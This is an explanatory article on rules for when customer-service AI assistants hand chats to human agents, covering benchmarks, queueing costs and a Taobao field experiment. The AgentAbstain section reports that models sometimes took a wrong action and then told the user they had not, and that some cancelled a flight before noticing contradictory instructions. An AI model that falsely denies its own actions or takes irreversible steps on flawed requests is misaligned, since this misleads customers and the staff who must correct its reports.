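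The model had learned to use a reliable figure for its accuracy but could not produce one itself. A company could supply the figure from its records, for example by telling the assistant that it correctly resolved 84% of the last 500 complaints about double charges. Someone would first have to check those 500 conversations.

Customer chats are also harder than these tests. Every case had two possible answers, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list as one of the limitations of their work, and the model had all its information at the start. In a chat, the assistant can ask a question, look up a payment or refund part of the amount, and each reply changes its chance of being right. An error might cost five dollars or five hundred. Escalation had no side effects in the experiment, but a real customer may have to wait or may give up.

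### Noticing a reason to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real service work with tasks that required several steps and software tools. It used 263 pairs of almost identical tasks, where one task in each pair contains a problem that makes it wrong to go ahead. A model earns the point for a pair only if it carries out the sound task and holds back on the flawed one. Always acting or always refusing therefore scores zero, and acting at random scores at most 25%.

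Holding back meant refusing or asking for clarification, because no human was available to take over. The test therefore measures whether a model detects a reason to stop, which it must do before it can hand over for that reason.

None of the 17 models reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 53.4% and GPT-5.5 with 52.5%. The oldest, GPT-4o, came last with 33.0%. The table shows how three of the better models scored on each of the eight kinds of problem, with an example of how each problem might arise at the shop.

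| Problem | Example at the shop | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The customer wants a refund but doesn't name the order | 69.4% | 55.3% | 60.5% |
| Ambiguous request | "Cancel it", when she has two open orders | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Conflicting instructions | She wants the shoes returned and also delivered by Friday | 63.5% | 68.6% | 40.6% |
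| High stakes | She asks for an action that would erase her whole account | 53.3% | 48.1% | 43.3% |
| Missing tool | The assistant has no means of making refunds | 96.7% | 80.0% | 75.4% |
| Tool failure | The payment system returns an error | 49.2% | 66.3% | 76.1% |
| Conflicting evidence | Two records disagree about whether she paid | 36.7% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Risk found on the way | The refund would go to somebody else's card | 74.2% | 66.7% | 60.7% |

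Each kind of problem had only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each task once, so small gaps within a row mean little. The differences between rows are clearer, with average scores across all 17 models ranging from 28% for conflicting evidence to 67% for missing tools. The double charge is a case of conflicting evidence, because the payment record and the customer disagree about whether the money has gone.

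The models carried out 81% of the sound tasks but held back on only 59% of the flawed ones. They were no more careful when an action would change records than when they only had to report something. When the problem emerged during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the model had received the evidence from a tool. A fixed check before any irreversible action might have prevented those failures, but making the assistant look up more information would not have.

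Some failures are worse for a customer than others. In 18% of the flawed tasks, the models avoided the wrong action but never explained that there was a problem. In 20% they took the wrong action, and in a further 3% they took it and then told the user that they hadn't. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A human agent who took over that conversation would have to deal with a lost booking, and perhaps a false note that the flight had not been cancelled.

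The models of late 2026 are stronger than any of the 17 tested, but they won't necessarily be better at holding back. Successive Claude and Gemini models scored higher mainly because they held back more reliably, by 13 points for Claude and 22 for Gemini. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models completed more of the sound tasks but held back on fewer of the flawed ones. A company would have to test each new release on both kinds of task.

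### Abstention in a working system

Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, worked on a live assistant at Shopify, whose software runs online shops. The assistant answers merchants' questions about their business. A large model receives each question and passes it to a smaller, specialised model. The small models tended to answer everything. The system doesn't allow searches by age or sex, but when a merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50, one small model searched the shop's customer labels for those words, and the assistant replied that there were no such customers.

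The researchers trained the small models to return such requests with a reason: the request is ambiguous, information is missing, the function doesn't exist, or another specialist should handle it. The large model can then ask the merchant a question, explain the limit or try another specialist. No human takes over at this point, although the same reasons would be useful in a handoff note.

Professional annotators labelled 1,202 requests, which the researchers used to adjust the instructions of four large models acting as judges. The judges then reviewed 13,800 real requests, and a request became a training example of abstention only if all four agreed on the reason.

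Training raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in the small models' instructions, without training, raised it only to 70.5%. Nearly all of the gain from training came on requests to select groups of customers, where about 24% of requests called for abstention. Training made no difference on questions about sales figures, where fewer than 2% called for it.

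In June 2026 Shopify ran the new system alongside the old one on 2,000 real queries. Outside experts rated 84% of the new system's sessions successful, compared with 71.5% for the old one. When a small model abstained, it was right 93% of the time, but it abstained on only 70% of the requests where it should have. The strict rule for choosing examples probably contributed to the missed requests, since it favours certainty over coverage. Missing 30% may be tolerable for sales reports, which a merchant can question, but it would be much less so for disputed payments.

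### What service benchmarks count

The best-known tests of customer service assistants, the tau-bench family, provide little information about handoffs. A language model plays the customer, and the assistant has to follow a company's policy and use its tools. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, lists airlines, shops and telephone support among the settings. The original benchmark scores a run by comparing the company's final database with the correct one, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes. Some tasks also require certain words in the assistant's replies.

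This makes the result objective, but a handoff doesn't by itself correct a record. If a passenger demands a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a program that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An assistant that immediately transferred every customer to a human would also leave the records unchanged, so it would pass those tasks too. On a task that requires a change, a sensible handoff would count as a failure.

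*J-tau*, from October 2026, reports that even after later revisions, some tasks are impossible or have no single right answer, and that the way the benchmark combines scores overrates some models. Newer benchmarks in the family test other abilities. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) tests how well and how efficiently an assistant works from a large body of documents, and *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) has 53 tasks in which AI systems build customer service assistants.

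Scoring handoffs properly requires asking separately whether a handoff was warranted and whether the assistant made one. In their compliance checks, Mazza and Levi use one model call to answer the first question from the whole conversation and another to answer the second from the assistant's last reply alone. Program code then compares the answers to catch both missed and needless handoffs. Opening a ticket that a specialist will handle counts as a handoff, but giving the customer a telephone number does not.

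### Signals that a detector can use

The easiest signal to get is the assistant's stated confidence. The company asks the model how sure it is and compares the answer with the threshold. Earlier research cited in *Act or Escalate?* found that stated confidence can be more accurate than the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. Stated confidence still needs correction. If the assistant is right in only 80% of the cases where it claims 90%, the company can treat 90% as 80%. GPT-5-mini's errors suggest that the company should make this correction separately for each kind of request.

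To check agreement between samples, the company puts the same question to the model several times and hands over if the answers differ. Five samples take about five times as much computing as one. The check can show when the model is guessing, but it misses mistakes the model makes every time. For example, an assistant that always takes "pending" to mean a temporary hold will give the same wrong answer five times.

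Asking different models should reduce that problem, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. In Shopify's work, the best single judge identified the right reason for abstaining with 90.5% precision and 90.4% recall. Requiring all four judges to agree raised precision to 96.2% and lowered recall slightly to 89.8%, but cost 20 times as much.

Sentiment is easy to measure but adds less than expected. When Liu and colleagues removed the emotion score from their 2020 detector, F1 fell by 1 point on clothing and 4 on makeup. It fell by about 4 and 6 points when they removed the comparison with earlier messages. Repetition shows that the conversation has stalled, whether or not the customer is angry. A polite customer who believes a wrong answer shows neither anger nor repetition.

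A detector can also ignore the words and look only at when messages arrive. Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov (2026), in *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, used a Hawkes process, a model in which every message makes another one more likely for a while. In its simplest form, the expected rate of messages at time *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *α* · exp(−*β*(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where *μ* is a base rate, the sum covers all earlier messages, *tᵢ* is the time of each one, *α* is the boost it gives, and *β* sets how fast the boost fades. If *β* is 1 per minute, 37% of the boost remains after one minute and 5% after three.

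Castellanos and colleagues applied several such models to 70,662 chats between customers of an American food delivery company and its human agents. Timing best predicted whether anyone would write again within a short period, such as 30 seconds. It was much less useful for telling whether the service was complete, because a customer who goes quiet may be satisfied, busy or fed up. A small text model trained on the company's chats was best at judging whether the service was complete, and large models working from instructions alone did poorly.

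Predicting the end of a chat differs from predicting a handoff, but both require a company to interpret silence. Silence is easy to misread, and the researchers estimate that about 19% of the chats closed too early.

The small text model is a separate classifier, as were the detectors of 2020 to 2022. A classifier needs little compute, so it can run on every message, and it doesn't inherit the assistant's tendency to overestimate its own ability. But it needs labelled conversations, and it may need new ones whenever the company changes its assistant or its policies.

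A service can combine several signals so that no single one determines whether to hand over. In Wu and colleagues' system, signals from the conversation can only prompt a possible handoff. Ordinary program code then determines whether it happens, using running counts of clarifying questions and requests for a person. The counts restart when the customer changes the subject, so a frustrating exchange about a delivery doesn't trigger a handoff during a simple question about sizes.

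### The price of watching every message

Reading every message with a large model soon becomes expensive, so Castellanos and colleagues propose running the timing model all the time, at almost no cost, and calling a text model only when the words are likely to determine the answer. They report a better balance of cost and accuracy than with either kind of model alone. Companies can do something similar for handoffs, and Alibaba already uses an algorithm to monitor its assistant's chats.

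By Shopify's figures, its cheapest judge cost 0.9 cents per check, or about 90,000 dollars a month for 10 million queries. Using all four judges would cost 1.83 million dollars a month.

Suppose the shoe shop has 100,000 conversations a month with eight messages each. Checking every message with the large model at Shopify's price would cost 7,200 dollars. If a cheap monitor passed on only one message in ten, the large model would cost 720 dollars. But the large model can't catch problems in messages the monitor doesn't pass on. If the monitor flags 90% of the conversations that need a human and the large model recognises 90% of those, together they catch only 81%.

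The value of the saving depends on how much a missed handoff costs. At 10 dollars each, 648 extra missed handoffs would use up the whole saving. If 10,000 of the shop's conversations needed a human, the large model alone would catch 9,000 of them, and the monitor could miss only about 7% of those before the saving was gone. A monitor based on timing alone would probably miss more. For a shop of this size, checking every message costs only about 7 cents per conversation, compared with 6 dollars for a human agent's time.

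Training the assistant to recognise its own limits can be cheaper than either. Xie and colleagues put the one-off cost at $3,293, about the same as 366,000 checks by the single judge. That covers the judges' work on the training examples and 24 hours of computing, but not the pay of the people who labelled the first 1,202 requests. The company would also have to repeat some of the work when its tools changed.

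A large model can also take over the conversation instead of only checking it, which may spare a human agent the case. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) measured what happens when a cheap model starts a task and an expensive one finishes it, while the user reveals the request bit by bit. On programming tasks, the cheap model alone scored 85 for 1.7 cents, and the expensive model alone scored 95 for 5.7 cents. Switching late scored 94 for 2.4 cents. On tasks that turned data into text, switching late scored 46 and switching early scored 49. Switching late did the most harm when the cheap model had already produced part of the final result, which the expensive model then had to work with.

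## How should the rule change when human agents are busy?

Handing the conversation about the double charge to a human agent costs 9 dollars if one is free. Any wait adds to that cost, and the wait varies through the day.

### How quickly waits grow

Service centres commonly estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, which goes back to the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang's work on telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. It needs the rate *λ* at which customers arrive, the average time *s* that a human agent spends on each, and the number of agents *n*. Multiplying *λ* by *s* gives the load *a*, the average number of agents at work. If *a* reaches *n*, the queue grows without limit. Below that point, the chance that a customer has to wait is

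*C* = *X* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*a*ⁿ/*n*!) × *n*/(*n* − *a*).

Each term in the denominator is the relative weight of one situation: nobody busy, one agent busy, two busy, and so on. *X* covers all the situations in which every agent is busy. The average wait, counting customers who get through immediately as zero, is

*W* = *C* × *s*/(*n* − *a*).

Suppose the shop has ten human agents who take eight minutes per case, so they can handle at most 75 cases an hour. At 60 handoffs an hour, the load is 8, *C* is 0.41, and the average wait is 0.41 × 8/2, or about 1.6 minutes. At 70 an hour, a sixth more, the load is 9.33, *C* is 0.77, and the wait is about 9.3 minutes, more than five times as long.

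If a minute of waiting costs 50 cents in lost goodwill, the handoff costs $9.82 at the lower rate, and the threshold for the double charge falls from 0.85 to about 0.84. At the higher rate, the handoff costs $13.63 and the threshold falls to about 0.77.

Those thresholds count only the customer's own wait. Her handoff also delays everyone who joins the queue behind her before it next empties. Customers together wait *λW* minutes per hour, so one more handoff an hour adds

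*W* + *λ* × d*W*/d*λ*,

where *W* is her own wait and the rest falls on other people. The table shows how large the second part becomes.

| Handoffs per hour | Average wait | Threshold, counting her own wait | Waiting that one more handoff adds for everyone | Threshold, counting everyone's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.6 minutes | 0.84 | 15 minutes | 0.72 |
| 65 | 3.4 minutes | 0.82 | 40 minutes | 0.52 |
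| 70 | 9.3 minutes | 0.77 | 175 minutes | Below zero |

At 70 handoffs an hour, one more adds $87 in waiting costs, more than the $60 cost of a mistake. The shop should still hand over some conversations, because the waiting cost of each extra handoff falls steeply as the rate drops. It should have the assistant keep the conversations that would benefit least from a human, until the threshold for handing over is right for the rate of handoffs it produces.

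Erlang C overestimates the longest waits because it assumes that nobody gives up. It also gives long-run averages, whereas an assistant can check the current queue. When all ten agents are busy, one becomes free every 48 seconds on average, so a customer who joins behind 20 others can expect to wait about 17 minutes.

### The assistant as gatekeeper

Researchers in operations management studied this decision before companies had capable chatbots, and they call the first stage of such a service a gatekeeper. *Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2020) gives the example of a general enquiries desk that settles simple requests and refers others to a complaints desk. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper who is less likely to succeed as problems get more complex, and works out the best referral rate for the firm. That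 rate depends on the cost of a failure and on how complex the customers' needs are, according to *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2020). Two shops with identical assistants should therefore have different handoff rates if one gets harder questions, so a target borrowed from another company is a poor guide.

Shumsky and Pinker also studied firms that can't see how hard each problem was or how able the gatekeeper is. In that case, bonuses based only on the referral rate do not always produce the best result, and the firm may also need to reward the number of customers served. A company that pays an outside supplier by containment rate could face a similar problem, since the supplier may know better which conversations the assistant could have solved.

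*Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2025) models a firm that makes many more decisions: whether to offer human agents, a chatbot or both, how many agents to employ, how much to spend on training the chatbot, and when agents should transfer a customer. The human agents are also gatekeepers, who can transfer customers to more expensive experts. An agent works through a list of possible solutions, each with its own duration and chance of success. After each failure, the agent can try the next solution, make a warm transfer, or make a cold transfer, which puts the customer in the next queue without any explanation.

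A warm transfer saves the expert time but costs the agent time. In slightly simplified notation, the cold transfer is the better of the two when

*R* × (*t* − 1 + *E*/*f* + *N*/*g*) ≥ the extra cost of the expert's time after a cold transfer.

*R* is what the agent's time earns per period, and *t* is the length of a warm transfer. *E* is 1 if no expert is free and 0 otherwise, and *f* is the chance that one is free in any period. *N* is 1 if a new customer is arriving and 0 otherwise, and *g* is the chance of an arrival in any period. Suppose an agent's time earns 2 dollars a minute, a warm transfer takes three minutes, *f* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.5. The left side is 4 dollars when an expert is free and no customer is arriving, and 10.50 dollars when no expert is free and a customer is arriving. If a cold transfer costs 6 dollars more in expert time, the agent should explain the case to the expert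 in the first situation but not in the second.

A human gatekeeper has more reason to transfer the current customer when new customers are arriving. Dada and colleagues tested this in a simplified model with room for six waiting customers and only cold transfers. Transferring after a failed attempt whenever at least three customers were waiting earned nearly as much as the best policy. But when the experts are busy, a warm transfer becomes less attractive, and the gatekeeper has more reason to keep trying to solve the problem.

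An assistant can talk to practically any number of customers at once, so it never has to hand one over to make room for another. Only the queue for human agents matters, and a long one is a reason to hand over fewer conversations.

The chatbot in Dada and colleagues' model tries every solution it has and then always makes a cold transfer. They based the model partly on interviews with a service provider in November 2022. Assistants can now write a handoff note almost instantly, so a warm transfer takes much less time.

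### Why a chatbot need not reduce staffing

Dada and colleagues calculated the best design for twelve combinations of wages and training costs. When training was cheap and wages were medium or high, the best design used a chatbot and no human gatekeepers. When training was expensive and wages were low, it used seven human agents and no chatbot.

They examined one case between these extremes in detail. Without a chatbot, the firm earned its highest profit, 1.70 per period, with three agents who transferred every customer they couldn't help at the first attempt. Adding a chatbot that solved about 30% of requests, with no other change, raised profit to 2.40. If the three agents also stopped transferring customers and worked on every problem until it was solved, profit rose to 2.70, because better service attracted more customers.

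The best design overall had two agents and earned 2.82. The chatbot therefore made it profitable to cut one agent, but keeping the third reduced profit by only about 4%. Most of the gain came from the chatbot and from letting the agents do more for each customer.

These figures come from a numerical example, and the model assumes that the chance an expert is free stays the same however many customers the firm transfers. If a firm added a chatbot and sent all the chatbot's failures to the same few experts, they would be free less often, so the firm might need more experts than the model implies.

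### Who should decide on the handoff?

In some companies, an employee first diagnoses the customer's problem, and an algorithm could take over the routing. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines when it should. The paper divides the complexity of a customer's problem into hard information, which both the employee and the algorithm can see, and soft information, which only the employee picks up in conversation. The firm can't check soft information, so it can't write a contract that fully controls how the employee uses it. The employee may refer too many customers, to save effort, or too few.

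The algorithm is the better choice when

|*b*| > *c*(*v*) × √*v*.

The employee's bias is *b*, and *v* is the variance of the soft information, so √*v* is its typical size. The factor *c*(*v*) adjusts for how many cases lie close to the decision under each arrangement. When there is very little soft information, the condition becomes |*b*| > √*v*. As a rough illustration, suppose the soft information typically moves a problem 5 points up or down a complexity scale. The algorithm should make the decision if the employee treats every problem as 8 points harder than it is, but the employee should make it if that bias is only 3 points.

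More soft information can also reduce the harm from the employee's bias while increasing the algorithm's errors. This may explain why humans still act as gatekeepers where problems are hard to predict.

Letting an algorithm screen customers before they reach the employee reduces the harm from too few referrals, but not the harm from too many. This is probably because the algorithm can send obvious cases straight to a specialist but can't stop the employee from referring the rest.

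An assistant that talks to customers shares traits with both sides of this comparison. It can learn from the conversation that the 60 dollars was somebody's food money, which an algorithm that sees only account data would miss. The company can also read the transcript afterwards, which makes it easier to check how the assistant used that information. Both are reasons to give the assistant more authority over routing, provided it notices such remarks. The case for an employee remains strongest where important cues don't appear in the transcript.

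### Sharing out a fixed number of places

The simplest way to account for limited staff is to assign a whole batch of cases together. Alves, Leitão and colleagues did this for fraud alerts in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). Separate models predict when the system and each analyst will be right, and a final component assigns the cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit.

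Suppose two human agents, Ana and Ben, can each take one more case. Ana would be right 98% of the time on the double charge and 95% of the time on a customs form. Ben would be right 95% of the time on the double charge and 70% of the time on the customs form. If the double charge comes first and goes to the better agent, Ana takes it and Ben gets the customs form. If each mistake costs 60 dollars, the expected cost is 19.20 dollars. Swapping the two cases cuts it to 6 dollars.

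If capacity is unlimited, choices based on the two predictive models approach the best possible choice of who should decide as the training data grow. When capacity is limited, the last component finds the best assignment within the limits, to the extent that the estimates are right. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The method needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, and the company can change the limits every day without retraining.

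Alves and colleagues also give a reason to avoid the joint training that Mozannar and Sontag proposed. A classifier that has learned to leave certain cases to humans will be weakest on those cases, but it will have to decide some of them when too few humans are available.

Deciding in batches suits overnight fraud reviews better than live chats. A chat customer won't wait for the shop to collect a hundred cases, so the assistant has to decide whether to hand off each chat without knowing who will arrive next.

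### Letting the queue set the threshold

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) modeled a system in which software keeps or removes each post as it arrives, then decides whether to send it to a human reviewer. The number of reviewers and the mix of posts both change over time. The paper cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers.

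Their rule sends a post of type *k* for review when

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*.

Here *r* is the expected harm per period of leaving the software's decision alone, and *ℓ* is the number of periods people will see the post. *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and *β* sets how much delay a given harm justifies. For the shop, suppose *β* is 0.5 per dollar. A payment dispute with an expected loss of 12 dollars would go to a human if no more than six other payment disputes were waiting. A delivery question with an expected loss of 2 dollars would go only if no more than one other delivery question was waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the system takes a post from the type with the largest queue, after adjusting for how quickly reviewers can deal with each type.

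Lykouris and Weng compare the rule with an ideal planner who has the same number of reviewers but no delays. The rule's extra harm per period grows at most with the square root of the longest time a post stays visible. Relying only on software, or sending everything to humans, can cause extra harm in direct proportion to that time. If posts stayed visible 100 times as long, the limit on the rule's extra harm would rise about tenfold, while the extra harm from the simpler policies could rise a hundredfold.

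They also ran a simulation of 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers kept switching between nine and two. The rule did nearly as well as the ideal planner. Policies that ignored the queue did much worse, even one that adjusted to the average number of posts and reviewers in each period.

In another simulation, the software had to learn which posts were harmful. A system that considered only the immediate benefit of each review never had any posts of one type reviewed, because it always ranked the other type as more urgent. It therefore never learned that 95% of the neglected posts were harmful. Lykouris and Weng address this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post whose label would help the system learn. A shop could likewise keep sending a few delivery questions to human agents during busy weeks.

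The method is harder to apply to handoffs because a customer in a queue usually has no answer, whereas the software's decision on a post stands while the post waits for a reviewer. The shop could similarly have the assistant give a provisional answer and a human agent check it later, as long as the answer has no irreversible effects.

### When the assistant gets worse

Reliability can change as well as the queue. If the shop switches to a new payment company that uses "pending" differently, the assistant may suddenly be wrong about many double charges without being any less confident. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system that moves at random between a normal state and worse ones. It hands a case over when

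expected cost of the system's error ≥ cost of the human's work + *V*(*Q* + 1) − *V*(*Q*),

where *V*(*Q*) is the expected future cost with *Q* cases in the human queue or in progress. The difference between the two values is the price of taking up one more place, and Wang and Rachev prove that it never falls as the queue gets longer. So as the queue grows, a case needs a higher risk of error to justify a handoff.

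When the system becomes less reliable, each case is riskier to keep, which favours more handoffs. But the system also expects to hand over more cases later, which makes places in the queue more valuable and favours fewer handoffs now. Wang and Rachev prove that the system should hand over more cases only if the first effect is at least as large as the second, which they assume is typical where errors are very serious.

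A simulation of content moderation covered 10,000 minutes, with ten cases arriving per minute. About every 20 minutes, the penalty for the system's errors doubled for an average of five minutes.

| Policy | Average total cost | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% |
| Threshold follows the queue | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Threshold follows the queue and reliability | 26.05 | 2.54% |

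Adjusting the threshold to the queue accounts for nearly all the savings, and adjusting it to reliability as well almost halves the severe errors. However, the fixed threshold was a weak baseline. It left an average of only 0.22 cases with the five reviewers, who must have been idle most of the time, so a fixed threshold that sent them more cases would probably have done much better. Wang and Rachev also give the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, but five people handling 1.2 each can handle only 6. These problems make the percentages less reliable than the direction of the results.

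Their most useful result for a manager is that sometimes no threshold can keep both the queue and the assistant's risks within limits. Suppose the shop's ten agents can handle 75 cases an hour between them. The shop decides that certain risks are too high for the assistant to take, which sends the agents at least 50 cases an hour in normal times and 110 when the assistant is unreliable. If it is unreliable a fifth of the time, the average is 62 an hour, which the agents can handle. If it is unreliable half the time, the average is 80, and the shop must either let the queue grow without limit or take risks it has ruled out.

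### Learning the threshold on the job

Wang and Rachev assume that the system knows how risky each case is. Saketos and colleagues drop that assumption, which is why their assistant uses pessimistic estimates of its own accuracy. It hands over when the estimate is below

1 − *M*(*Q*)/*c_w*,

where *c_w* is the cost of an error, as before, and *M*(*Q*) is the cost of the handoff plus all the extra waiting it is expected to cause. In their main tests an error cost 1, a handoff 0.25, and each case in the queue 0.03 per round. With no waiting the threshold would be 0.75. Because the human finished a case in only 35% of rounds, it could never exceed 0.69, even with an empty queue, and it fell as the queue grew. Once eight cases were waiting, the assistant could not hand over at all.

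Saketos and colleagues prove a limit on how much having to learn adds to the total cost. If the assistant's accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold at every level of confidence, this extra cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root. Going from 10,000 questions to a million would multiply the logarithmic limit by 1.5 and the worst-case limit by about ten. The researchers also prove that no other method can do much better in general.

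In the experiments, two small Qwen models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as the confidence score. On school and competition mathematics, a rule that trusted this score without correcting it did about as well as the learning method. On medical exam questions it failed badly. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Trusting the score added 20 to 65 times as much extra cost as the best learning method did. Ignoring the queue also raised costs substantially whenever the human couldn't clear each case before the next one arrived.

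The proofs and tests assume that the human agent is always right. They also treat every error as equally serious, so when the queue is full, a customer who has lost $6,000 is no more likely to reach a human than one who has lost $6.

### Does a busy queue justify worse service?

All these rules let the assistant take more risks when human agents are busy. Wang and Rachev openly accept the consequence, writing that "optimal quality standards are not absolute but relative to available capacity." Critics can fairly object that a customer's right to a correct answer shouldn't depend on when she writes.

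Suppose 100 customers have been charged twice, and the assistant has an 80% chance of resolving each case correctly. At a quiet time, the cases go to human agents, who get 5 wrong. When agents are busy and the threshold has dropped to 0.77, the assistant keeps the cases and gets 20 wrong. This saves the 100 customers about 15 hours of waiting in total, and others in the queue also wait less. But each person saves only a little time, while 15 more customers get a wrong answer.

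Human gatekeepers also change their standards under pressure. *Gatekeepers at Work* examines a maternity unit where midwives with more patients gave fewer epidurals to women with straightforward needs and referred more of the complex cases to doctors. The effect was surprisingly large. This shows that a fixed standard is hard to keep even without an assistant, though it doesn't make the lower standard right. With an assistant, the company at least has a record of the threshold, so it can see how often the threshold fell and which customers were affected.

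A callback makes waiting less costly for the customer, so the threshold doesn't have to fall as far. If waiting at home for a call costs the customer 10 cents a minute instead of 50, a 9.3-minute wait costs 93 cents, and the threshold is 0.83 instead of 0.77. Callbacks also move work from busy hours to quiet ones. They can't help when every hour is busy, and they don't suit a customer whose card a thief is using at that moment.

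Customers can also keep their place in the queue while the assistant tries to help. In a design by Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents*, each customer joins the human queue on arrival, so a failed attempt costs her no time there. They prove that such a service can take more customers and still shorten the expected wait, as long as the number of customers grows by a factor of no more than

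*s* / (*u* × *s_u*).

Here *s* is the average time a human needs per question, *u* is the share of questions the assistant can't answer, and *s_u* is the time a human needs for each of those. If questions take a human 8 minutes on average, and the half that the assistant can't answer take 10 minutes each, the factor is 8/(0.5 × 10) = 1.6.

Oshrat and colleagues tested the idea on 20 people who needed help with a computer game. One operator served either 11 customers alone or 18 with the assistant, and most of the customers were simulated. People waited about as long for the operator in both cases, but with the assistant they got their answers in a little over half the time and were more satisfied. The proof assumes that the assistant quickly recognises what it can't answer, which many models still do poorly.

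Urgent cases can go to the front of the queue. At 70 handoffs an hour, if one in ten is urgent and those customers go first, they wait about 0.7 minutes on average, and everyone else waits 10.2 minutes instead of 9.3. The extra wait is small, and it protects the people with the most to lose. But if half the cases are marked urgent, the others wait more than 17 minutes. Priority also helps only customers who reach the queue, so a company still has to decide which cases go to a human regardless of the threshold.

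When a queue is long every day, hiring is often better than moving the threshold. At 70 handoffs an hour, an eleventh agent would cut the average wait from 9.3 minutes to 2.4. That saves customers about 480 minutes of waiting every hour, worth 240 dollars at 50 cents a minute, while the agent costs 45 dollars an hour at 6 dollars per eight-minute case. At 60 handoffs an hour, the same agent would save only about 30 dollars' worth of waiting, which is less than the agent costs. If the threshold drops every Monday morning, the shop needs more people on Mondays. A moving threshold is useful for a surge that began ten minutes ago, because the shop can't hire somebody that quickly.

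## Does it matter how early the human takes over?

A customer who waits a long time for a human agent, or who stays with an assistant that rarely hands over, may be angry by the time someone takes over. The best field evidence on whether this matters comes from an August 2024 experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, reported in May 2026 in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

Taobao's human agents are remote freelancers who chat with about three customers at a time. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an assistant from 15 to 31 August, and another 345 to continue handling every chat themselves. The researchers compared how each group's results changed from the first half of the month, using data from 680,676 chats.

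The assistant took only standard requests that Alibaba considered suitable for it. These eligible chats made up 5.8% of the total. Each one had a designated human agent who could watch it and take over at any time, so customers did not have to join another queue.

### Shorter chats and lower ratings

With the assistant, eligible chats became 16.8% shorter, but their average rating fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The effect on repeat contacts therefore seems small but may not be zero.

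Customers rated only 17% of all chats. The proportion was similar for both groups of agents, which makes the comparison fairer, but the customers who gave ratings may not be typical of the rest.

The percentages for duration need a small correction because the researchers modelled the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which works well only for small changes. A coefficient *b* means a change of exp(*b*) − 1, so −0.168 means that chats became 15.5% shorter.

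### Four ways a supervised chat could go

To find out when supervision worked, the researchers sorted 11,069 supervised chats by whether and why a human agent took over. They paired each with an eligible chat that an agent in the other group had handled from the start. The two chats in each pair were similar in twelve ways, including the topic, the agent's earlier performance and how annoyed the customer's first message sounded. The table shows how the supervised chats differed from their human-only matches.

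| What happened | Share of supervised chats | Duration, as reported | Duration, corrected | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handoff: the request went beyond the assistant's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21.0% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional handoff: an algorithm detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50.4% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| The human agent took over without an alert | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10.0% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
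| No handoff | 35.0% | −64.6% | −47.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

After a technical handoff, the human agent needed more time but served the customer as well as if no assistant had been involved. After an emotional handoff, the customer waited longest for a solution, was more likely to come back, and gave a much lower rating.

Customers who never reached a human gave ratings almost as low, although they came back no more often than the customers they were matched with. The assistant seems to have solved their problems about as often as a human would have, so the researchers think these customers disliked how it communicated.

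Chats without a handoff also account for about two thirds of the overall fall in ratings, and emotional handoffs for less than a fifth. These estimates come from weighting each group's loss by its share of chats, which gives an average loss of 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the randomised comparison.

### Why frustrated customers reached a human late

Alibaba used two algorithms to monitor the assistant's chats. One tracked what the customer wanted and triggered a technical handoff when the request changed or no longer fitted the eligible categories. The other looked for wording that suggested frustration or other negative feelings and triggered an emotional handoff.

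The algorithm for technical handoffs can react as soon as a customer mentions a new problem, while the one for emotional handoffs has nothing to detect until something has gone wrong. In the researchers' charts, emotional handoffs come late in the chat, when customers' messages have become clearly negative. Technical handoffs and agents' own takeovers come much earlier.

Those charts measure timing as a fraction of the whole chat, including the part after the handoff, so a short ending can make a handoff look late. But the delay also appears in the number of exchanges before the handoff. The average number of exchanges after each kind of handoff, and their share of the whole chat, imply that customers had about three exchanges with the assistant before a technical handoff, between three and four before an agent stepped in without an alert, and nearly seven before an emotional handoff.

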